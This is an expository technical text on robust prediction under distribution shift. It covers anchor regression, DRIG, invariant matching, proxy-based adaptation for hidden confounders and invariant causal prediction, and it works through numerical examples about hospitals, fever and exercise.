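Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, argue that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large, and that protecting against shifts of any size sacrifices too much accuracy when the actual shift is moderate. Their method protects against shifts up to a chosen size. It needs an "anchor" $A$, a variable that nothing else in the model affects and that explains some of the differences within the training data. The hospital where each patient was treated could be an anchor.

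Let $r_b = Y - b^\top X$ be the error of a linear predictor with weights $b$, and let $P_A r_b$ be the best linear prediction of this error from the anchor. When the anchor is a set of hospital labels, $P_A r_b$ is the average error at the patient's hospital. With all variables centred, anchor regression chooses

$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[(r_b - P_A r_b)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r_b)^2\big].$$

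At $\gamma = 1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalizes errors that differ systematically between hospitals more heavily. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the solution approaches two-stage least squares, which economists use to estimate causal effects. If the anchor affects the target only through the features, and varies enough across the data, this limit gives the causal coefficients.

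For linear SCMs, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective equals the predictor's worst-case risk over a class of added shifts. These shifts move the variables in the same directions as the anchor does in training, and $\gamma$ limits their squared size relative to the training shifts.

Suppose that the thermometers in the running model read 1 too high at half of the training hospitals and 1 too low at the others, so that $X_2 := Y + N_2 + A$ with $A = \pm 1$. The best weights on exposure and fever add up to 1. With weight $w$ on fever, the objective is

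$$(1-w)^2 + w^2 + \gamma w^2,$$

which is smallest at $w = 1/(2+\gamma)$. This is the weight that ordinary training would give fever if the thermometers' errors had variance $\gamma$ instead of 1. Anchor regression in effect trains on exaggerated versions of the differences between hospitals. The table shows the risk when the thermometer at a new hospital reads $t$ too high.

| $\gamma$ | Weight on fever | $t = 0$ | $t = 1$ | $t = \sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ | $t = 5$ |
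|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\tfrac12$ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 6.75 |
| 1 (least squares) | $\tfrac13$ | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| 5 | $\tfrac17$ | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| $\infty$ (exposure only) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting $\gamma = 5$ gives the lowest possible worst-case risk for shifts up to $\sqrt5$. The resulting predictor does better than exposure alone until the shift reaches about 3.46, and worse beyond that. Christiansen and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The predictor with the lowest worst-case risk for the class of shifts we planned for does at least as well in the worst case as the causal function if the actual shifts lie within that class, but may do worse if they go beyond it.

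Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate anchor regression with a hidden common cause $H$, where $X := A + H + N_X$ and $Y := X + 2H + N_Y$. The anchor $A$ is $\pm1$, and $H$ and the noises have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, while least squares gives $\tfrac53$. After $X$ shifts by 1.8, the risk is 5 for the causal coefficient, 4.66 for least squares and 4.29 for anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$. So even the exact causal coefficient does not give the best predictions here.

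Anchor regression protects only against the kinds of shift that occur in training. If the training hospitals differ in their patients' exposure and all their thermometers agree, it returns $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$ for every $\gamma \geq 0$. This predictor is right for further shifts in exposure, but increasing $\gamma$ will not protect it from a faulty thermometer.

Anchor regression also does not account for differences in variance. Suppose the thermometers at half of the hospitals are imprecise, with $X_2 := Y + 2N_2$, but none of them reads too high or too low on average. The average error is then zero at every hospital, so the penalty is zero and the method gives the same answer as least squares.

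Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, remove this limitation with a method they call DRIG, for "distributional robustness via invariant gradients". Let $R^e(b)$ be the risk in training environment $e$ and $\omega^e$ the weight given to that environment, with weights that add up to 1. DRIG minimises

$$\min_e R^e(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega^e \Big(R^e(b) - \min_{e'} R^{e'}(b)\Big).$$

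DRIG penalizes the amount by which the risk in other environments exceeds the risk in the environment where it is lowest. Its guarantee assumes that one training environment, the reference, has the smallest shifts. Under this assumption, DRIG has the lowest worst-case risk over shifts whose means and variances, taken together, exceed those of the reference by up to $\gamma$ times the average excess in training. When environments differ only in their means and the reference has no shift, DRIG is the same as anchor regression.

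With the imprecise thermometers and $\gamma = 5$, DRIG lowers the weight on fever from 0.29 to 0.11, which protects against noise variances up to 8.5. At that limit its risk is 0.89, compared with 1.20 for anchor regression and 1 for the predictor that uses exposure alone.

Neither method needs a causal graph, but somebody has to choose $\gamma$. Shen and colleagues say that without data from the deployment environment, this choice has to come from knowledge of the field. The training data show the directions of past shifts but not how much larger the next one will be.

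### Choosing with a few labelled examples

A worst-case guarantee is most useful to someone who knows nothing about the new environment, but often a little information is available. Shen and colleagues give the example of predicting intensive-care patients' heart rates 48 hours after admission. A new hospital has the features of many patients right away, and the first few of these heart rates two days later. Shen and colleagues use such data to tune DRIG to the new hospital.

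Kostin and colleagues prove that, when choosing between two candidate predictors trained elsewhere, a number of labelled examples on the order of $1/\Delta$ is enough to do as well as the better one. Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the candidates' risks in the new environment. In the four-feature model, if we know the graph and the shift set but not the size of the shift, the candidates could be the full model and the predictor from $\{1,2,4\}$.

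Simply comparing the candidates' average losses can require far more examples. In general, the random error in an average of $n$ losses is about $1/\sqrt n$, so detecting a difference of $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ examples. For $\Delta = 0.01$, that is 10,000 instead of 100, ignoring constant factors.

The smaller number is possible because two good predictors make similar predictions. If one candidate is the best linear predictor, the average squared difference between its predictions and the other candidate's is exactly $\Delta$. The difference between their losses on a single example then has a standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt\Delta$, and its average over $n$ examples has a random error proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta/n}$. That error falls below $\Delta$ once $n$ exceeds a constant multiple of $1/\Delta$.

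The paper's procedure splits the labelled examples into two halves. It trains a new model from scratch on the first half and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. If no candidate remains, it returns the new model. This step keeps the old data from making the result much worse than training from scratch. On the second half, it combines the remaining candidates into one predictor, discards those too far from the combination, and repeats until it discards no more.

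The guarantee requires bounded features and a bounded target, plentiful training data, and more labelled examples than a minimum that grows slightly faster than the number of features. The gap between the better candidate and the best linear predictor for the new environment must also be small compared with either $\Delta$ or the error that $n$ examples allow. This last condition is restrictive in the four-feature model. A model retrained on all four features in the new environment would have risk $\tfrac13$, so the risk of the predictor from $\{1,2,4\}$ is always $\tfrac16$ above the best. When $t$ is just over 1.22, $\Delta$ is much smaller than $\tfrac16$ and the guarantee is of little use.

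Simulations in the paper support this. With four labelled examples and eight candidate feature sets, the procedure does well when the shift is small or large, but for medium shifts it does worse than the predictor from $\{1,2,4\}$. With eight labelled examples, the gap is much smaller.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that no method can succeed with fewer than $1/\Delta$ examples, apart from constant factors. With fewer, any method that must pick one of the two candidates will, in some problems, pick the worse one with at least a fixed probability. A method that can use the data in any other way, such as averaging the candidates, will in some problems have a risk at least $\Delta/8$ above the best possible, again with at least a fixed probability.

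Despite these lower bounds, a small labeled sample can be useful, because candidates are hardest to tell apart when their risks are close, and choosing the wrong one then does little harm. If 100 examples can't separate two candidates, their risks probably differ by only a few hundredths. A non-invariant predictor is also easier to reject when the shift is large. For linear SCMs with added shifts of size $t$, its risk rises in proportion to $t^2$, apart from exceptional parameter values. The number of examples needed to reject it therefore falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, down to the minimum that the theorem requires. A hospital that can label a few dozen cases therefore has less reason to give up an informative symptom in advance.

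### Beyond the training range

All these comparisons assume that a predictor has learned the right function for the feature values in the new environment. No method can guarantee this outside the training range without assumptions about the function's shape. Christiansen and colleagues show that the problem can be worse for predictors that trade some stability for accuracy.

They distinguish interventions by what happens to the dependence between the features and the target's noise. A stuck thermometer removes the dependence, while a thermometer that reads 2 too high preserves it. Assume that the training data determine the causal function within their range. If every intervention removes the dependence, the earlier bound of $4\delta^2K^2$ on the excess worst-case risk applies, where $K$ limits the function's slope and $\delta$ the distance of new points from the training range. If every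 intervention preserves it, the bound for the predictor that is worst-case optimal under one model consistent with the training data is

$$12\,\delta^2K^2 + 32\,\delta K\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the target's noise. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $K = \sigma = 1$, the bounds are 0.04 and 3.32. They are only upper limits, so the actual difference may be much smaller.

Anchor regression has a further weakness outside the training range. Its guarantee holds only if the anchor affects the features linearly, which lets us calculate how far a new anchor value will move them. Suppose altitude affects exposure and all the training hospitals lie below 1,000 metres. If the effect is linear, their data determine the shift at 3,000 metres. If the effect could follow any continuous curve, the shift could be any size. Christiansen and colleagues prove that in the second case, when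 the features and the target's noise are dependent, every predictor except the causal function can do arbitrarily badly, even if the causal function itself is linear.

Their own method, NILE, extrapolates by assuming that the causal function continues in a straight line beyond the training range. That assumption can fail too. In the earlier example, where expected severity levels off at 1, a straight line has risk 17 at an exposure of 5.

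Using an effect of the target as a second predictor can limit this damage. If the thermometer still works, the average fever at an exposure of 5 is 1, and the trained predictor $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$ gives an average prediction of 3. Its error is $-2 + \tfrac12 N_Y - \tfrac12 N_2$, so its risk is 4.5. That is still high, but it is about a quarter of the risk of predicting from the cause alone, because the fever reading reflects how ill the patient actually is.

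## What happens when the target's own mechanism or a hidden common cause changes?

Predicting from direct causes is safe only if no shift changes the target's equation and no unmeasured variable affects both the target and its causes. Both conditions can fail in Reddy and colleagues' example of predicting which households receive food stamps. US states have different eligibility rules, so the same household may qualify in one state but not in another. States also differ in economic policies that are missing from the data and may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps.

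### When the rules change

Suppose one state gives food stamps to every household with a monthly income below 2,000 dollars, while another sets the limit at 3,000. A household with 2,500 dollars gets nothing in the first state and food stamps in the second. Because the target's own mechanism differs between the states, no set of household features has an invariant relationship with food stamp receipt.

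One solution is to add the income limit as a feature. Receiving food stamps then depends on income and the limit through the same equation in both states. But this requires knowing which rule changed, and the training data must include enough different limits for the model to learn their effect.

If nobody recorded the rule, the target's effects may still reveal it. Du and Xiang (2022), in *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response*, show how this works in linear models. Suppose that the effect of exposure on severity in the running model varies between hospitals, perhaps because they face different strains of the virus:

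$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad Y := aX_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + N_2.$$

The best predictor at a hospital with slope $a$ is $\tfrac12 aX_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$. A new hospital that hasn't measured severity can't estimate $a$ by regressing severity on exposure. But fever equals $aX_1 + N_Y + N_2$, so the best prediction of fever from exposure is $aX_1$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1, X_2] = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid X_1] + \tfrac12 X_2.$$

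Both weights are now the same at every hospital. At the new hospital, we regress fever on exposure, which requires no data on severity, and then average each patient's predicted and actual fever. If $a$ changes from 1 to $-1$, this predictor still has risk 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the trained predictor $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$ and 5 for exposure alone.

Du and Xiang call this the invariant matching property. It holds if, for some feature $X_k$ and some feature sets $R$ and $S$,

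$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S] = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[X_k \mid X_R] + \eta^\top X$$

with the same $\lambda$ and $\eta$ in every environment, where $\mathbb{E}$ now stands for the best linear prediction.

Finding these weights takes at least two training environments. At a single hospital with $a = 1$, predicted fever equals exposure, so we can't tell from the data which one should get the weight of $\tfrac12$. At a second hospital with $a = 2$, the best weight on exposure is 1, which is half the slope of predicted fever, so the weight of $\tfrac12$ belongs on predicted fever.

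The target must also have at least one child among the features, because otherwise the features carry no information about its new equation. For example, we can't infer a third state's income limit from household incomes there. Du and Xiang's longer paper, *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (2022), lets the features' mechanisms shift too. At least one child of the target must then keep its mechanism and must not descend from a child whose mechanism shifts. If the variance of the target's noise changes, so do the best weights on predicted and actual fever. We can still use predicted fever alone, which equals $aX_1$, but the risk is then the new noise variance.

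Unlabelled data can't confirm that the child's mechanism is unchanged. Suppose that $a$ stays at 1 and the fever equation becomes $X_2 := -Y + N_2$. Exposure and fever then have the same joint distribution as when $a = -1$ and the fever equation is unchanged. Predicting $Y$ by averaging actual fever with the fever predicted from exposure now has risk 6.5, while predicting it from exposure alone has risk 1.

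Du and Xiang tested their method on 500 random linear models with ten features each. They varied the target's coefficients by up to 2 across the training environments and by up to 10 at deployment. The method had a lower median error than least squares, anchor regression and the stable-blanket method of Pfister and colleagues, none of which allows for such changes. These models all met the method's conditions. In the longer paper, they also let the protected child shift. Mild shifts had little effect on the median error but made the errors much more variable.

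The search for a matching relation is slow because it tries every combination of a feature to predict, the features used to predict it, and the features used in the final predictor. Du and Xiang's formula gives 113,490 combinations for nine features and about 143 million for fifteen. *Generalized Invariant Matching Property via LASSO* (2023) instead treats the search as a regression in which most weights are zero.

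### A hidden common cause

Let $U$ be a person's general health, which nobody measures, $X$ the amount they exercise and $Y$ their fitness:

$$U := m + N_U, \qquad X := U + N_1, \qquad Y := X + U + N_Y.$$

The noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and $m$ is the population's average health. Exercise improves fitness, but healthy people also exercise more and would be fitter anyway.

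In training, $m = 0$. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 3 and the variance of $X$ is 2, so the best predictor is $1.5X$. The causal coefficient is 1, because one more unit of exercise raises fitness by one unit if health stays the same. The extra 0.5 is there because exercise is evidence of good health. If average health changes to $m$, the errors of the two predictors are

$$Y - 1.5X = \tfrac12 U - \tfrac12 N_1 + N_Y, \qquad Y - X = U + N_Y,$$

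and their risks are $1.5 + \tfrac{m^2}{4}$ and $2 + m^2$. At $m = 4$, the trained predictor has risk 5.5 and the causal coefficient has risk 18. Healthier people exercise more, so the trained predictor captures half of the direct effect of better health on fitness, and the causal coefficient captures none of it.

Now suppose that average health stays at 0 but a compulsory programme sets everyone's exercise to 4. Fitness becomes $4 + U + N_Y$. The trained predictor gives 6 and the causal coefficient gives 4, so their risks are 6 and 2. The amount a person exercises no longer gives any information about their health, but the trained predictor still uses it as if it did.

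In this model, the trained predictor does better than the causal coefficient no matter how much average health shifts, but the causal coefficient does at least as well when a programme sets how much people exercise. The choice between them therefore depends on what changed, not on how much it changed.

Exercise is the only measured cause of fitness, but $\{X\}$ is not an invariant feature set because the best prediction, $1.5X + \tfrac{m}{2}$, depends on average health $m$. The best prediction also changes if only the exercise equation changes. Exercise is a collider between the shift node and health, so conditioning on it opens a path from the shift node through health to fitness. If a campaign adds 4 to everyone's exercise, the best prediction becomes $1.5X - 2$, because a given amount of exercise now indicates worse health.

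### Relationships that differ between environments

Reddy and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that shifts in hidden common causes are widespread and that good prediction under such shifts requires relationships specific to each environment. They use this argument to explain results on real datasets, which a later section covers.

Their demonstration is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The target rises with $X$ in each environment, but a regression on the pooled data has a negative slope. In their tests, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and two other methods designed for new environments behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of $X$ for each environment, such as its mean and standard deviation, recovered the positive slope.

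An example with simple numbers shows why. Let $U$ be the level of disease in a region, $X$ the amount of treatment a person gets and $Y$ their health, with

$$X := U + N_1, \qquad Y := X - 2U + N_Y.$$

Three training regions of equal size have disease levels 0, 4 and 8. Within each region, one more unit of treatment $X$ improves health by one unit. But the regional averages of treatment and health are $(0, 0)$, $(4, -4)$ and $(8, -8)$, so the pooled regression of health on treatment has slope $-0.83$. If we add each region's average treatment $\bar X$ as a feature, the best predictor is $X - 2\bar X$, which has the correct slope of 1 on individual treatment.

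The negative slope would mislead anyone deciding whom to treat, but it isn't a bad predictor. In a fourth region with disease level 12, the pooled regression has risk 6.2, while the causal slope of 1, with the intercept that best fits the training data, has risk 257. The predictor $X - 2\bar X$ has risk 1.

Reddy and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem about mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable tells us about another. Write $E$ for the environment. The chain rule for mutual information gives

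$$I(X;Y) = I(X;Y \mid E) + I(Y;E) - I(Y;E \mid X).$$

The theorem implies that the last two terms cancel when a hidden common cause shifts and the features either all cause the target or are all caused by it. The information available for prediction would then equal the information the features carry about the target within environments.

The proof doesn't work in general. For features that cause the target, it uses the inequalities $I(X;E \mid Y) \ge I(X;E)$ and $I(Y;E) \ge I(Y;E \mid X)$. But the chain rule also implies that

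$$I(X;E \mid Y) - I(X;E) = I(Y;E \mid X) - I(Y;E).$$

The first inequality makes this difference at least zero and the second makes it at most zero, so both can hold only if it is zero. The exercise model is a counterexample. Suppose there are many environments, whose values of $m$ are normally distributed with variance 6, and all noises are normal. Exercise then carries 1 bit of information about fitness within each environment and 2 bits in the pooled data, whereas the theorem would make these equal.

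A simpler argument still supports using environment-specific relationships. Knowing the environment adds $I(Y;E \mid X)$ to the information the features give about the target, and this quantity is never negative. With the same distribution of $m$, the best predictor from exercise alone has risk 1.875, and also knowing $m$ reduces this to 1.5. The argument applies to any shift that changes the distribution of the target given the features, whether the shift comes from a hidden common cause or a new eligibility rule. To benefit in a new environment, we have to find out which relationship holds there.

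In the exercise model, unlabelled data are enough to adjust the predictor only if we know that the shift was in health. When only health shifts, average exercise equals $m$, so we can predict $1.5X + \tfrac12 \bar X$, which has risk 1.5 at any level of average health. But the campaign that adds 4 to everyone's exercise produces exactly the same distribution of exercise as a rise of 4 in average health. After the campaign, the adjusted predictor has risk 17.5, compared with 5.5 for the unadjusted $1.5X$.

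*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues) studies the harder case where training can't use any features from the new environment. Its method trains a separate expert model for each value of the hidden cause. Reddy and colleagues point out that this method requires a discrete proxy for the hidden cause and assumes that every value of that cause in the new environment also occurred in training.

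### Proxies for the hidden cause

A proxy is a measured variable that carries information about an unmeasured one. Suppose people in the exercise model also rate their own health, so that $W := U + N_W$, where $N_W$ is independent noise with variance 1. Ordinary training then gives the predictor $\tfrac43 X + \tfrac13 W$. Its risk is 3.11 when average health rises by 4, compared with 5.5 without the rating, and 3.33 when a programme sets exercise to 4, compared with 6. With eight such ratings, each with its own independent noise, the risk after the rise in health would be 1.26, close to the risk of 1 if we could observe $U$.

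Reddy and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where each additional proxy lowered the error. They also proved that a proxy adds predictive information within environments if it is informative about the target given the other features and the environment. They claim that such a proxy always makes the relationship between features and target more stable, but their proof assumes that conditioning on the environment reduces the information shared by proxy and target, which is often but not always true.

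We can also use a proxy to adapt to a new environment. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, do this without recovering the hidden variable. They use either data from several training environments or an extra measured variable that lies between the features and the target. The method relies on a "bridge function" $h(X, W)$, whose average at any given $X$ and $U$ equals the expected value of $Y$. In the exercise model, expected fitness is $X + U$ and the average rating is $U$, so $h(X, W) = X + W$. To find $h$ without observing $U$, we look for a function that satisfies

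$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y - h(X, W) \mid X\big] = 0$$

in every training environment. Two environments with different values of $m$ are enough to determine the weights here. In the new environment, we then predict

$$\mathbb{E}'\big[h(X,W) \mid X\big] = X + \mathbb{E}'[W \mid X],$$

where $\mathbb{E}'$ is the average there. This takes a regression of ratings on exercise in the new environment, but no measurements of fitness. It gives $1.5X + 2$ when average health rises by 4 and $1.5X - 2$ after the campaign, which are the best predictions from exercise in each case.

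The table compares the risks of all five predictors.

| What changes | Ordinary training, $1.5X$ | Causal coefficient, $X$ | Adjusted for average exercise | Rating as a feature | Bridge function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| average health rises by 4 | 5.5 | 18 | 1.5 | 3.11 | 1.5 |
| a campaign adds 4 to exercise | 5.5 | 2 | 17.5 | 3.11 | 1.5 |
| a programme sets exercise to 4 | 6 | 2 | 18 | 3.33 | 2 |
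| people rate their health 4 higher | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.11 | 17.5 |

The bridge function does well until people start to rate their health differently, and then it does worst. Using the rating as an ordinary feature is never the worst choice and needs no data from the new environment, but its risk more than doubles under every shift in the table.

Unlabelled data can't always show whether a proxy is still reliable. Zuo and Wang study a model in which a target has a hidden cause $H$ and a measured cause $C$:

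$$Y := H + C + N_Y, \qquad W := H - C + N_W.$$

With all variances equal to 1, the best predictor using $C$ and the proxy $W$ is $1.5C + 0.5W$, which has risk 1.5. Predicting from $C$ alone has risk 2. Now add independent normal noise with variance 8 to either $H$ or $W$. Either change raises the variance of $W$ from 3 to 11 and, because the variables are normal, produces the same joint distribution of $C$ and $W$. The predictor with the proxy has risk 3.5 either way, but $C$ alone has risk 10 if the noise is in $H$ and 2 if it is in $W$. We should therefore keep the proxy only if the noise is in $H$. Zuo and Wang conclude that choosing correctly requires other information, such as knowledge of which shifts can occur.

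The bridge method also needs a proxy that distinguishes the values of the hidden cause. For discrete variables, the usual condition is that the matrix of probabilities $P(W \mid U)$ is invertible. A yes-or-no health rating therefore can't distinguish three levels of health.

Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, relax this condition. Their example is predicting how long drones from a new manufacturer can hover. Manufacturing quality is hidden, and an inspector's grades are the proxy, but the inspector can't tell some levels of quality apart. They put quality levels in the same class if those levels lead to the same distribution of grades. They prove that the best predictor for the new manufacturer can still be determined if the training manufacturers mix these classes in sufficiently different proportions.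 With three classes, this takes at least three training manufacturers.

The result also assumes that quality differences within a class don't affect the outcome. Suppose the inspector gives the same grade to drones of two quality levels, which hover for 20 and 30 minutes. If every training manufacturer produces equal numbers of both, drones with this grade hover for 25 minutes on average. A new manufacturer that makes only the better kind would get the same grades, and the prediction would be 5 minutes too low. Rahiminasab and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can't be tested directly. They suggest checking whether better proxies or more varied training environments improve predictions in the new environment, but that requires some outcomes measured there.

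## Can data from several environments reveal which relationships will hold?

The d-separation test for invariance requires a causal graph and a shift set. Often we have neither, only measurements of the target and its possible causes from several environments. Peters and colleagues address this case. If no intervention changes the target's mechanism, the target's parents are an invariant feature set. We can therefore test every feature set against the data and reject those that do not appear invariant, which narrows down which features could be the parents.

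### Invariant causal prediction

Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty set, test whether the target has the same conditional distribution given that subset in every training environment.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 0.05.
3. Output the features that all the kept subsets have in common.

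In the linear version, a subset passes if regressing the target on it gives the same coefficients and the same error variance in every environment. A fast check is to fit one regression to the pooled data and compare the mean and variance of its errors between environments.

Suppose in the running model one environment has the original exposure equation $X_1 := N_1$ and another has $X_1 := 2N_1$. With unlimited data, the four tests give these results.

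| Subset | Best predictor and risk, first environment | Best predictor and risk, second environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{\}$ | $0$; $2$ | $0$; $5$ | rejected |
| $\{X_1\}$ | $X_1$; $1$ | $X_1$; $1$ | kept |
| $\{X_2\}$ | $\tfrac23 X_2$; $\tfrac23$ | $\tfrac56 X_2$; $\tfrac56$ | rejected |
| $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$; $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$; $\tfrac12$ | kept |

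The two kept subsets share only exposure, so ICP outputs $\{X_1\}$, which is the correct answer.

The guarantee takes two lines to prove. The set of parents is invariant, so the test rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. Whenever the test keeps it, the intersection of all kept subsets cannot contain anything else. Writing $\hat S$ for the output,

$$P\big(\hat S \subseteq \mathrm{Pa}(Y)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

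ICP may run thousands of tests, but it needs no correction for multiple testing, because its error guarantee depends only on the test of the true parents. If ICP wrongly keeps some other subset, the output can only shrink, because it is the intersection of all the subsets kept.

Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in each of 100 linear-model settings. ICP named a false cause in no more than about 5% of datasets, while every competing method did so at least 40% of the time in some settings. ICP was less successful at finding the complete set of parents. It had the highest success rate in 23 settings, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-normal noise.

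### When ICP finds all the parents

For linear SCMs with normal noise and unlimited data, Peters and colleagues prove that the output includes every direct cause of the target if the interventions are varied enough. One environment per feature is enough if the intervention there acts on that feature alone, either by fixing it at a value other than its mean or by changing the mean or variance of its noise. A single extra environment can also be enough if it disturbs the noise of every feature by independent random amounts.

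Fewer interventions are often enough. Suppose that age affects both exposure and severity directly, and that only the exposure equation differs between environments. A subset without exposure leaves the path $s \to \text{exposure} \to \text{severity}$ open. A subset with exposure but without age opens the path $s \to \text{exposure} \leftarrow \text{age} \to \text{severity}$, because exposure is a collider on it. Every invariant subset therefore contains both variables, and ICP identifies age as a cause even though its mechanism never changed. Peters and colleagues prove that, except for coincidental parameter values, one intervention is enough when it acts on a parent that all the other parents affect directly.

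Such coincidences are easy to construct. In the four-feature model, $X_1$ and $X_2$ cause the target $Y$ with equal weight, and $X_3$ and $X_4$ are its effects. If the second environment raises $X_1$ by 1 and lowers $X_2$ by 1, the distribution of $Y$ doesn't change. The empty set then passes the invariance test, so ICP outputs no features.

### Gene deletions in yeast

Peters and colleagues tried ICP on activity measurements for 6,170 yeast genes. One environment consisted of 160 samples of normal yeast, and the other pooled 1,479 samples from strains that each lacked one gene. When looking for the causes of a gene's activity, they left out any strain that lacked that gene, so that no intervention acted on the target.

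The researchers also used the deletions to check ICP's predictions. If ICP correctly identifies gene A as a cause of gene B, deleting A should change B's activity. To keep the check separate from training, they divided the deletion strains into three groups and tested whether A was a cause without using the group that contained the strain lacking A. They counted a prediction as correct if deleting A moved B's activity into the lowest or highest 1% of its distribution in normal yeast. About 9.2% of randomly chosen pairs meet this criterion.

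ICP produced eight predictions that could be checked against the data, and six were correct. All eight were significant at the 0.01 level after correction for multiple testing. If the eight checks were independent, random guessing would do this well about once in 70,000 attempts. Four other methods each got only one or two of their eight top-ranked pairs right. Random guessing would get at least two right about one time in six.

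This is good but narrow evidence that ICP can find causes in real data. The check counts both direct and indirect causes as correct, and ICP made only eight predictions from about nine million possible pairs. The count also depends on the researchers' decision to discard any target gene that no subset of predictors fitted well. When they relaxed this requirement, ICP made 21 predictions, of which nine were correct. The journal version of the paper, *Causal Inference by using Invariant Prediction* (2016), treats the extra errors as expected when the data don't meet the model's assumptions of linearity and no hidden common causes.

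### Why the output is often empty

With only one environment, there is nothing to compare, so ICP keeps the empty set and outputs nothing. The same happens if the environments differ only in the fever equation, because the overall distribution of severity is then the same in all of them. ICP therefore cannot identify the target's causes from changes to its effects. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) say in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that the output easily collapses to the empty set when there are too few interventions. Small samples have a similar effect because they weaken the test, which then keeps too many subsets.

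ICP also outputs nothing when it rejects every subset, but in that case the empty output is a sign that an assumption is wrong. In the exercise model from the previous section, hidden health affects both exercise and fitness. If a campaign adds 4 to everyone's exercise in one training environment, average fitness changes, so the test rejects the empty set. The best prediction of fitness from exercise changes too, so the test rejects $\{X\}$ as well.

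Peters and colleagues suggest a weaker test for such cases. A coefficient $\gamma$ passes if $Y - \gamma X$ has the same distribution in every environment, whether or not this difference is independent of $X$. In the exercise model, the campaign raises the mean of $Y - \gamma X$ by $4(1-\gamma)$, so only the causal coefficient $\gamma = 1$ passes. The weaker test is harder to compute with many features because ordinary regression can no longer find the coefficients to test.

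A curved relationship can also make the linear test reject the true parents. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) instead tests whether the target is independent of the environment given each subset of predictors, which doesn't require the relationship to have a particular shape. When the paper applies this test to national fertility rates, the results suggest that infant and under-five mortality are important, though it acknowledges that assuming no hidden common causes is debatable here. How much the method can detect depends heavily on the independence test. The paper suggests trying linear ICP first and switching to the nonlinear version if the linear test rejects every model.

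If the target's own mechanism changed in a few unknown environments, ICP can keep any subset of predictors that is invariant across all but a fixed number of environments. This makes subsets harder to reject, so the method then needs many environments to be useful.

When its assumptions are violated, ICP can return an indirect cause of the target instead of an empty set. *Causal Inference by using Invariant Prediction* gives an example where $X_1$ affects $X_2$, $X_2$ affects the target, and a hidden variable affects both $X_2$ and the target. When $X_1$ shifts, ICP outputs $\{X_1\}$. The paper proves that, under faithfulness and with unlimited data, every feature in the output is still a direct or indirect cause of the target.

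### Making environments by splitting a dataset

That result assumes the environments come from interventions. People with a single dataset sometimes create environments by splitting it, and which variable they split by is critical.

Peters and colleagues split data on 4,739 American pupils by whether they lived more than 10 miles from a four-year college, and looked for causes of completing a bachelor's degree. Distance from a college precedes the degree, so the degree can't affect it. ICP kept 1,565 of the 8,192 possible subsets of features. The 90% confidence intervals excluded zero for only two features, the pupil's test score and whether the father had a college degree. Nobody could check these answers by experiment, and Peters and colleagues present them only as an illustration.

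Splitting the data by an effect of the target can make ICP return the wrong variables with high confidence. As we saw earlier, dividing patients by whether their fever is above average changes the relationship between exposure and severity, so ICP rejects $\{X_1\}$. It also rejects the empty set, because feverish patients are more severely ill. But the split depends only on fever, so once we know a patient's fever, knowing their group adds no information about severity. Both $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ therefore pass, and ICP outputs $\{X_2\}$. This output includes an effect of the target and omits the real cause, and more data would make the error more certain.

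### The number of subsets

A set of $d$ features has $2^d$ subsets, about a thousand for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues first used a regression method to select ten candidates for each target gene, then tested only the 176 subsets with at most three candidates. Such a shortcut is safe only if it keeps the true parents. If the selection may miss a parent with probability up to $\alpha$, the guarantee weakens from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$.

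Gu and colleagues prove that no search method can avoid this problem in general unless P = NP. They consider two environments with linear relationships and exactly known covariances, so sampling error plays no part. Even then, it is NP-hard to decide whether some subset of variables has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. A fast algorithm that could always decide this would imply fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which is what P = NP means.

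The proof uses 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle that asks whether each variable in a list can be set to true or false so that many short conditions all hold. Gu and colleagues translate any such puzzle into a pair of covariance matrices so that each solution corresponds to one invariant subset. Deciding whether an invariant subset exists is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle. A variant of the proof covers cases where the covariances identify a largest invariant subset, so the difficulty doesn't come from ambiguous data.

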